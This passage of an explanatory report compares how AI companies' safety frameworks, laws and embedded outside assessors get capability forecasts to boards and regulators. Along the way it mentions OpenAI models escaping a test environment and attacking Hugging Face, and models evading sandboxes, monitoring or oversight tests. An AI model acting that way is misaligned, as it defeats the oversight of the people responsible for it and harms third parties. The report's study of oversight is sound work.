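In the invented Heron 3 example, engineers had to start building a safeguard by mid-February. Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, the January forecast would have gone into a monthly report, and the directors would probably have had it before the deadline. Under the 2025 rules, the advisory group could recommend the safeguard to the chief executive in February, but if it didn't, the next required document would be the Capabilities Report in November. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety documentation for continuing a reinforcement learning run, which would reach reviewers earlier, while a model is still in training. OpenAI said at the time that it was still writing the framework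 for this documentation.

### What OpenAI's directors see

In the later version, OpenAI removed the automatic delivery of documents. The board kept the power it had in the 2023 version to reverse a decision or order a different course. Commentators sometimes describe the change as a loss of the board's power, with directors now merely "given visibility" into the process, but that phrase was already in the 2023 version.

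In 2023 OpenAI promised that directors would receive appropriate documentation "without needing to proactively ask". *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* quotes the company's announcement at the time that the advisory group would review all reports and "send them concurrently to Leadership and the Board of Directors". Under the 2025 version, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from executives, but the framework does not require that the committee receive reports by default.

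| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular report | Monthly, from the Preparedness team, including forecasts | None; a Capabilities Report before each covered launch |
| Recipients | Advisory group, executives and board | Advisory group |
| How directors get documents | Automatically | By requiring them from executives |
| Who appoints the advisory group | Executives, in consultation with the board | Executives |
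| Who can reverse a decision | The board | The board |

Simultaneous delivery matters because executives who receive a report first can ask for changes, attach an explanation, or settle the question before the directors hear about it. If both get the same report on the same day, a director can compare the forecast with the executives' account of it. A committee that has to ask for forecasts can only ask for those it knows about, and it might not know about one that an executive has already rejected.

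The committee also has sources of information besides the framework. OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that the committee, announced in May 2024, oversees major model releases. In September 2024 the company had said that executives would brief the committee on safety evaluations for those releases, and that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the committee was satisfied. A good briefing could well include forecasts, but it would come around the time of a launch, and executives would choose what went into it.

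Lead time also limits what directors can achieve by reversing a decision. If they reverse a launch decision in November, they can prevent the launch but can't recover the nine months in which engineers might have built a safeguard. The decision most worth reviewing in light of a forecast is often a budget decision that an executive made, or failed to make, long before there was a model to release. The framework makes the chief executive responsible for resources and lets the committee review decisions, but a decision not to fund something may leave the committee nothing to review.

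### The May 2026 framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the requirements of California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. The new document supplements the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. It refers readers to the 2025 rules for details of deployment decisions, so the chief executive still makes those decisions on the advisory group's recommendation.

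The new framework adds a second board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the EU. Its directors oversee systemic risk there, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether they can stop a release or which reports they receive. Material changes to the framework must automatically go to both these directors and the Safety and Security Committee, which is now part of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board. This requirement doesn't cover evidence about a model.

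The two frameworks also define serious harm differently. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Suppose OpenAI's analysts estimate a 1 in 50 chance that a model will enable a $2 billion attack. The newer framework covers that risk, but the damage is well below the older one's definition of severe harm. If the analysts answer each group using the framework it knows best, the directors in Ireland will hear about this risk and the committee in America may not, although both oversee the same model.

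The most useful addition for forecasting may be that OpenAI must now document why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. For example, an analyst could write that the justification fails if better tools double the model's success rate at finding software flaws, and a director could ask six months later whether that has happened. However, the analyst doesn't have to forecast how likely the condition is or when it might occur.

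These rules may not last long. OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) in The Next Web. It was still applying the existing thresholds on 1 September, when it classed Astra as its first Critical model.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

That same August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The report attracted particular attention because, a few weeks earlier, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

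OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told several outlets, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the claim and wrote that, as far as it understood, the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when Constantin added the denial to her article, *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

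Both accounts describe work divided by subject, as Constantin noted. They differ on whether the subject leaders still form a team and on why they were reorganised. OpenAI had described the reorganisation as streamlining before a planned stock market listing, according to the Financial Times. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", as quoted in CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

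Whichever account is right, the 2025 framework gave the Preparedness team no duties. The 2023 version assigned the monthly report to the team, while the 2025 version refers only to "our team" and doesn't assign the reports to anyone in particular. OpenAI could therefore have dissolved the team without breaking its written rules. The May 2026 framework does list a head of preparedness among those who may propose changes to it. OpenAI's August statement named no successor to Scandinaro.

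Constantin's original article argued that after the change "no single team now holds the whole picture". This could be a real loss for forecasting. Suppose three subject leaders each give the next model a 10% chance of crossing a Critical threshold in their own area. Any one crossing would require the same expensive security system, and the company's accountants have calculated that building it early is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is above 20%. Each leader's estimate is below 20%, so none of them asks for the money.

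The company needs the chance that at least one threshold is crossed. If the three outcomes are independent, that is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

which is enough to justify the system. If they depend entirely on one thing, such as whether a new training method works, the three crossings happen together or not at all and the chance is still 10%. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and nobody can work it out from three separate reports. Someone has to ask the three leaders what their forecasts have in common.

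Abilities in different areas can also make each other more dangerous. According to OpenAI's framework, a model with strong cyber skills that could also act alone for long periods might get around the company's sandboxes and monitoring. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk. If a cybersecurity leader forecasts only hacking ability and a colleague forecasts only long-term autonomy, both forecasts might be accurate and still miss the combined risk.

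Dividing the work still has advantages. A biologist is likely to make better forecasts about biology than a generalist, and a forecaster who sits with the people building the model hears about a new training method sooner. OpenAI similarly argued in its 2023 framework that separate risk categories let it use specialists. Jain, who manages the three leaders, or the Safety Advisory Group, which draws on several departments, could still combine the forecasts. But OpenAI doesn't ask either of them to do so in its published rules, and if one person does it out of habit, it may stop when that person leaves.

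Such departures are common. In July, Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, had reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the departing head's role. That arrangement may help a forecast reach the people planning the next training run, but it also makes the same person responsible for safety warnings and for the work those warnings might interrupt.

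### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025 until February 2026, required staff who thought that a new model was still below the next threshold to make the case in a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to make sure that the company designs and follows the policy properly, then decided together whether the case was good enough.

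If they chose to deploy the model on that basis, they first had to share the decision and the underlying report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic designed the Trust to elect a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. The policy gave the Trust no veto over a launch, but its members can affect future decisions by choosing directors.

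The officer has more power than OpenAI's advisory group in one respect, because a shared decision is harder to ignore than a recommendation. But in October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to an insider, its chief science officer Jared Kaplan. This is close to the combination of roles that the EU's code of practice advises against. Kaplan is probably better able than most people to understand a forecast about training, but he also has more reason than most to want the training to continue.

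Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 and later versions rely on two new documents. A Risk Report describes what the company's models can do, how they might cause harm and what safeguards are in place, and assesses the overall risk and whether the benefits justify it. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for future safety work. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, describes its governance commitments as similar to those in the previous policy.

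The rewrite has a larger effect on what the company must do in response to a forecast. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Under a rule like that, if a forecaster predicts that a model will cross a threshold in October, the chief executive must have the safeguards ready by then or pause.

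In its current policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It makes no unconditional commitment to follow the stricter recommendations alone, because a pause by one careful company might let less careful ones set the pace. The roadmap goals are public, and the company promises to grade its progress on them openly, but it says they are "not hard commitments". The same October forecast now gives the chief executive a reason to speed up work on a goal. Anthropic can still decide to pause, as it made clear in version 3.1, but an executive who receives an unwelcome forecast now has more freedom to respond in other ways.

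One threshold now includes a forecast. Anthropic will consider AI research highly automated if, among other conditions, it observes "or expect[s]" the pace of AI progress to double. An expectation can therefore be enough before anyone has measured a doubling. Under the policy, the company determines what it expects, so the outcome depends heavily on whose forecast its leaders believe.

According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.2 has required the company to brief the Trust regularly since April 2026. It also lets the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic chooses. These powers are useful for a part-time body because trustees who doubt an optimistic report can ask for an expert to review it instead of working out what is wrong themselves, and can reject an expert who seems too close to the company.

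The briefings are probably the nearest thing at either company to OpenAI's old monthly report, since trustees don't have to wait for a launch or know what to ask for. But a Risk Report describes the models at the time it comes out, and the roadmap describes what Anthropic intends to do about safety. A trustee could read both without finding a probability that the next model will cross a threshold by a certain month.

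### Google DeepMind and other companies

When a Google DeepMind model reaches one of the alert thresholds described earlier, staff prepare a response plan. Under the framework the company published in February 2025, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve that plan. The framework lists three councils as examples: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council.

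Google DeepMind has published a little about two of its councils. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, from April 2025, the company said that its co-founder Shane Legg leads the AGI Safety Council, which analyses risks from very capable AI and recommends safety measures. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. Its chairs at that time were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a senior director.

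On paper, a body that approves a plan has more power than one that only recommends. But the framework lists the councils as examples joined by "and/or", so an outsider can't tell which will review a particular model or whether one can approve a plan that another would reject. The framework also doesn't state whether the chief executive can overrule them, and it gives the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, no specific part in the process. A Google DeepMind forecaster may know whom to convince, but a new employee couldn't learn this from the published text.

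Microsoft and Amazon, whose frameworks also date from February 2025, leave the decision to senior executives. At Microsoft, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, receive the assessment of a model and a recommendation on whether to deploy it, and they make the final decision. When a model crosses a threshold at Amazon, the testing team tells the company's lawyers, its chief security officer and the senior vice president in charge of the team that built the model. The senior vice president may have the most to lose from a delay, but the chief security officer gets the warning as well. Senior leaders then have to approve the safeguards before launch.

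| Company | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides | Role of directors or trustees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Committee can require reports; board can reverse decisions |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer, and outside reviewers for some Risk Reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 version) | Trust receives regular briefings and approves outside reviewers |
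| Google DeepMind | One or more councils | The same councils approve the response plan | No specific role |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executives for AI governance, or delegates | General board oversight |
| Amazon | Testing team, then senior executives | Senior leaders | No specific role |

OpenAI's clauses look comparatively strong in the last column because OpenAI is the only one of the five companies to state in writing that its board may reverse a decision. Boards elsewhere can also overrule a chief executive under ordinary company law, but directors who see the power written down can at least infer that someone expects them to consider using it.

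### Grades for the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 study mentioned earlier, compared 12 companies' published frameworks more systematically. The researchers graded how fully each framework met 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process.

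The total scores ranged from 8% to 34%. They were low partly because companies have not copied each other's good ideas. A framework that combined the best existing clause on every criterion would have scored about 50%. Almost all the companies also lacked a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate and a clear level of AI capability at which they would stop development. Without these limits, executives can accept a forecast and do nothing, for example when a forecaster estimates a 3% chance of a catastrophe but the company has never said whether 1% or 5% is too much.

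The percentages depend on which criteria the researchers chose, how much weight each one carried and how generously they read vague clauses. They are not probabilities, and a score of 34% does not mean that a company is four times as safe as one with 8%. The benchmark is also demanding, since the nuclear and aviation industries have had decades to develop their rules, and some of those rules may suit AI badly. The scores are already partly out of date because Anthropic replaced its policy two months after the study and OpenAI added its second framework in May.

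A more basic limit is that the researchers graded documents. A company could earn marks for an advisory committee that its executives ignore, while another with a short, vague policy might have a chief executive who reads every forecast. Meeting minutes would help distinguish these companies, but companies rarely publish them. OpenAI doesn't publish how often its executives reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations or decide without it, or how often the board committee asks for a report. The 2025 change from automatic delivery to delivery on request would have cut the directors off almost completely if the committee never asks, but would have made hardly any difference if it asks every month.

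Internal complaints could reveal some of how AI companies handle forecasts. OpenAI lets employees report possible violations of its framework, and in March 2026 Anthropic published a wider set of channels, including one for informal questions about whether something breaks its policy. These channels work best when a rule is clear. A forecaster whose warning went unread for six months might have a serious grievance but no violation to report, because no rule required anyone to read it.

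Companies occasionally publish their own lapses. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several, including a round of tests that finished three days late. In a lapse involving forecasting, staff had not designed their tests in one area to establish the policy's sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic explained that its techniques could not yet give confident predictions of that kind, and staff had relied on observation and "rough predictions" instead. The company judged the risk minimal because abilities were growing fairly smoothly, and said numerical predictions might become necessary later.

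## What laws and outside assessors add to the internal reports

A company can rewrite its own reporting rules, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it stopped sending reports to directors automatically, but laws are harder for it to change. The European Union and California now require the largest AI companies to file some of their reasoning about risk with officials, and New York will from January 2027. Some companies have also let outside assessors work in their offices and check the evidence that staff give to leaders.

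### The EU's forecasting duty

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models that pose systemic risk. It presumes such a risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold. The notice can arrive before training ends, but it mainly concerns the amount of computing.

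The code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, requires a forecast. Each signatory sets risk tiers based on what a model can do, then must estimate when it "reasonably foresee[s]" having a model above the highest tier it has already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and forecasts that several companies produce together. The company must also justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

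The maker of Heron 3 could comply with the code by giving a 50% chance of reaching the next tier by October and an 80% chance by the following spring. It could probably also comply by writing "between six months and four years" and adding a few reasons. The code doesn't require anyone to score either answer later. The estimate may also become outdated, because a company might review the framework containing it only once a year unless something prompts an earlier review. If task length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year.

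The company sends the unredacted framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. It must also give the office a separate model report by the time it puts the model on the market. This report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and covers its tests, safeguards and any reports from outside evaluators.

Inside the company, the code calls for a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body to oversee how executives handle these risks. It would make sense for that committee to receive the date estimate, but the code doesn't specifically require anyone to send it there.

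Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A forecast that turns out wrong is not in itself a breach.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk using the same figures as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

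The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries could give officials early notice of a model the public has never seen, but the law doesn't require the company to make predictions about its next model.

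SB 53 also gives some employees a route to the board. Large developers must let staff who work on the risk of serious incidents report dangers anonymously, and must share these reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director accused in the report. A forecaster whose February warning about Heron 3 went unread could use this channel if she believed in good faith that the company was creating a specific and substantial danger. A 15% chance of crossing a threshold might not qualify. Even if it did, directors might not hear of it until May, a third of the way through the nine months needed to build the safeguard.

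New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to follow California's law closely. The amendments removed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of severe harm. The amended law mostly requires companies to publish and report information, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

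| Document | Who receives it | When | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU framework, with date estimate | AI Office | Within five business days of the company confirming it | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU model report | AI Office | By the time the model goes on the market | The same |
| California framework | The public | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
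| California summary of internal-use risk | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on the company's own schedule | The same |
| New York framework | The public | From January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| New York incident report | New state office | Within 72 hours | The same |

### Defensive paperwork

If a regulator will read a forecast, the company's lawyers have good reason to make it vague, with a range such as "2027 to 2032" that is unlikely to embarrass anyone. Forecasters may also stop putting awkward numbers in writing, which would leave the company's leaders worse informed than they were before the law.

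Even a dull report leaves a record. Directors who receive a 15% estimate in February can't claim in November that nobody warned them. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who ignore clear warnings or never set up a way to receive them. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let such a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had seen positive tests for the bacteria, but the board had no regular process for hearing about food safety.

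These suits are hard to win because shareholders have to show bad faith, not just poor judgement. The record also offers no protection if directors never see it. The EU estimate goes to the AI Office and California's risk summary goes to an emergency agency, but neither set of rules requires the company to give its directors a copy. A board could fix this by asking for every such filing to be included in its regular papers.

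### METR inside Anthropic

Outside assessors used to test a finished model shortly before launch. These tests could not have caught OpenAI's Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier in development, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Embedded assessors work inside the company and can see some of the same evidence as its forecasters.

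Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices using its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

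METR had already begun a large assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It had access from 12 August to 29 October, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR saw internal training data and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

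That range affects how long a company has to prepare safeguards. Suppose a forecaster used the old rate to predict that a model would cross a threshold in 12 months. At 1.3 times the old rate, the model would cross it in just over nine months, so a safeguard that takes nine months to build would barely be ready. At twice the old rate the company would have six months, and at three times the old rate it would have four.

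METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Doubling the pace of progress is one of the conditions in Anthropic's threshold for highly automated research, so a reader of the private report would have had more reason to prepare for the threshold being crossed.

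In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. The public learned this on 5 November, almost four months later.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose this and to list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and now its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

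Under earlier terms, Anthropic had more control over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) but redacted nothing. The review drew only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it. The most likely explanation for the later redactions is that assessors with deeper access see more that a company wants to keep secret. Because of such redactions, outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on more points, but Anthropic's directors and trustees can avoid this by asking for the unredacted version.

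An outside assessor that depends on a company for its fees may also hesitate to deliver a forecast that would delay the company's next model. METR relies on donations, though AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to work as an embedded evaluator, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

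### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, but the agreements the company announced on 16 November grant narrower access. One of the assessors, the nonprofit lab Transluce, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

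| Assessor | What it examines | Main audience or output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; possibly its monitoring systems later | An independent assessment of the run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch problems such as deception | A public report, with the full version for a board committee |
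| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers |

None of the four is asked to forecast what the next model will be able to do. METR's work is probably the most useful for decisions before launch, since it could find bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed during a training run.

OpenAI limits how outside assessors can talk to its staff. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects its relationships with them to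 deepen.

These limits matter particularly for forecasts, because a forecaster's real view may appear only in a chat message or a conversation, especially if lawyers have softened the written version. Apollo Research can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

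OpenAI can ask assessors to remove confidential information and to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI set out in September include time to fix findings before they become public. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but for an early warning it reduces the time others have to prepare. A two-month delay would leave a government seven months to prepare instead of nine, while OpenAI's leaders, who see the draft, would lose no time.

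Transluce's agreement helps directors most, because the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. For this one report, that restores the automatic delivery that OpenAI dropped from its framework in 2025. The committee's access matters even more because Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

If Transluce objects to a redaction or a refusal of access, it starts with its contact at OpenAI and can then go to executives and the committee. If that fails, it can raise concerns with the committee directly. OpenAI still decides whether to grant extra access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what the company declined. The pilot runs for six weeks from early December, and OpenAI approves the staff who take part. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot.

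### Abaluck's forecast trigger

The laws and agreements so far produce reports that leaders may read and set aside. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), by the economist Jason Abaluck, proposes that forecasts should trigger regulation. A government agency or its contractor would give several AI models read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading company. Each model would estimate the probability of particular disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if a company carried on as planned. If the probability rose above a set level, the company would have to pause work on more advanced models until it fell back below that level.

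The forecasters would run in secure environments and release only probabilities, plus sealed explanations for the regulator. This protects trade secrets, but a board that sees its probability rise from 2% to 6% with no explanation won't know what to fix. Abaluck concedes that such a forecast can show the need for action without showing which action to take.

Abaluck wants each forecast to be as precise as a prediction market contract. In his example, OpenAI releases GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. The forecast is the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident then kills at least a million people by June 2029, with GPT-7 as a necessary or substantial cause. This wording still leaves open whether a weak filter counts as an enhanced safeguard and how much help from GPT-7 is substantial. The agency would presumably write these definitions, and companies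 would lobby over them because a small change in wording could determine whether they have to pause.

Abaluck also suggests that the headline number might be the highest of the separate risks. This can hide the combined risk, as can separate forecasts from OpenAI's subject leaders. With five independent 4% risks, the headline number would be 4%, below a 10% trigger, although the chance of at least one disaster would be about 18%.

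**Scoring a rare disaster.** Abaluck measures accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose a disaster has a true chance of 1% a year, and one forecaster gives 1% every year while another gives 0.1%. In each year without a disaster, the second forecaster gets the better score (0.000001 against 0.0001), although her estimate is ten times too low. There is about a 60% chance that fifty years pass without a disaster, and she would then still have the better score.

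Abaluck proposes scoring the same forecasters on more frequent events, such as release dates, the test results of unreleased models and security incidents short of disaster. This would reveal which forecasters are careless or badly calibrated on ordinary questions, and whether inside information helps, which he wants to establish before regulators rely on the system. But a model that predicts test scores well may still predict attackers' behavior poorly, so security incidents are the best of his substitutes because they involve real attackers.

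A pause would also prevent anyone from checking the forecast that caused it, so the track record would include only forecasts too low to trigger a pause.

Companies would gain a lot by making their records look reassuring. Staff could discuss worrying results aloud and put only good results in writing. If executives could see the probabilities, they could also learn which kinds of document raise them. Abaluck proposes audits, as well as penalties for wilful concealment that include criminal charges and the loss of permission to train models.

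Penalties would have to be severe to deter concealment. If a pause would cost the company $180 million, the cost of the nine-month delay to Heron 3, and concealment had a 10% chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed $1.8 billion. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too small, and the EU's 3% of turnover would be enough only for a company with turnover above $60 billion. Even then, it would be hard to prove that a researcher deliberately left a doubt out of her notes.

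Abaluck also suggests that companies could pilot the system themselves. A pilot without an automatic pause would give them less reason to distort their records, and high forecasts could be scored as well as low ones. A board could ask for a pilot now and have the results sent directly to its safety committee.

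## Release decisions shaped by a forecast, and some that bypassed the process

Boards rarely receive a forecast about a particular release. OpenAI commissioned forecasts about the GPT-4 launch before it took place in March 2023, because it worried that the launch would push competitors to rush and take less care over safety.

### GPT-4 and the forecast about racing

OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the timing of GPT-4's release, the publicity around it and the way the company sold the model would affect measurable signs of racing among AI developers. The forecasters predicted that waiting a further six months and launching more quietly than with GPT-3 would each reduce racing.

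OpenAI reported this in GPT-4's system card, the safety-testing document it published with the model. The card says concern about racing was one reason OpenAI had already spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions, but the company did not wait another six months. It doubted that a quiet launch would help much, because recent launches had shown that publicity is hard to control when a product gives ordinary people a new ability. The obvious example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI introduced in November 2022 as a modest research preview.

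Anthropic released its first Claude model on the same day as GPT-4, and Google opened its Bard chatbot to the public a week later. Both companies had started work long before, so their timing is poor evidence about the effect of GPT-4. Nobody can score the prediction about a delay, since OpenAI didn't delay. OpenAI could have asked for a forecast that was easier to check, such as how many rival models would match GPT-4 within a year of a March launch.

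OpenAI called the method experimental. It gave no probabilities and did not report how large an effect the forecasters expected. It also didn't say whether the forecasts had changed anyone's mind, so an outsider can't tell whether executives considered waiting six more months and decided against it, or had settled on March before they asked for the forecasts. OpenAI didn't fully control the date, because Microsoft had been using GPT-4 in Bing since early February.

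### What OpenAI's directors heard in 2022 and 2023

Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when ChatGPT launched, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had no advance notice of the launch and learned about it on Twitter. She also said that Sam Altman had on several occasions given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that this made it basically impossible for the directors to know how well those processes worked.

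Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes two cases involving the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body for reviewing new models. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that it had approved only one. At about the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the safety board's approval. A director learned of the test from an employee in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

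Hagey also reports a dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI launched in November 2023. Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department thought the model didn't need the joint board's review. When she checked with the company's top lawyer, he didn't know where Altman had got that impression.

The board dismissed Altman that month, and he returned within days. He has said he very significantly disagrees with Toner's recollection. Two directors who joined afterwards, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied in The Economist that ChatGPT had been a research project built on GPT-3.5, which had already been available for more than eight months. They also cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that product safety concerns had not caused the dismissal. Microsoft at first denied that its tests in India had used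 OpenAI's new model, then told the New York Times that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of that model.

Taylor and Summers have a point about ChatGPT. A capability evaluation in November 2022 would have found little that was new, because the underlying model was old. OpenAI's staff failed to predict the public's response, and a board briefing would probably have contained the same mistake. The India test is more serious because the model was new, a review process existed, and the directors heard about the lapse by accident. OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's conclusions, and the summary doesn't settle whether Altman misdescribed the approvals.

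### Claude Opus 4

In February 2025, Anthropic forecast a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter protections, called ASL-3. The forecast appeared in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had shown growing ability to help with biological weapons in tests. The company said it was already preparing the protections.

Claude Opus 4 was ready three months later. In one trial, Anthropic asked people without specialist training to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored about 25% on average, and those who also had the model about 63%. Anthropic had ruled out every earlier model reaching the threshold, but decided it could not do so for Opus 4. It launched the model on 22 May 2025 with the protections switched on, including filters for dangerous biology requests and more than a hundred security controls against theft of the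 model.

The May tests were inconclusive, and Anthropic never established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but the February forecast was still useful. Engineers had been working on the filters for months, so adding them didn't delay the launch. If the company had waited for the trial, it would have had to choose between delaying the release and releasing the model without protection.

Anthropic also made the standard somewhat easier to meet. Eight days before the launch, a new version of its policy took effect that no longer required ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as employees with unusual access or skill. The change may have had good technical reasons, since few companies can stop such people. Still, a director who read the forecast in February and the announcement in May could have missed that Anthropic had weakened the requirement in between. Anthropic didn't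 publish a number for "substantial", so readers can tell that the forecast was right but can't score it more precisely.

### OpenAI's warnings about biology and hacking

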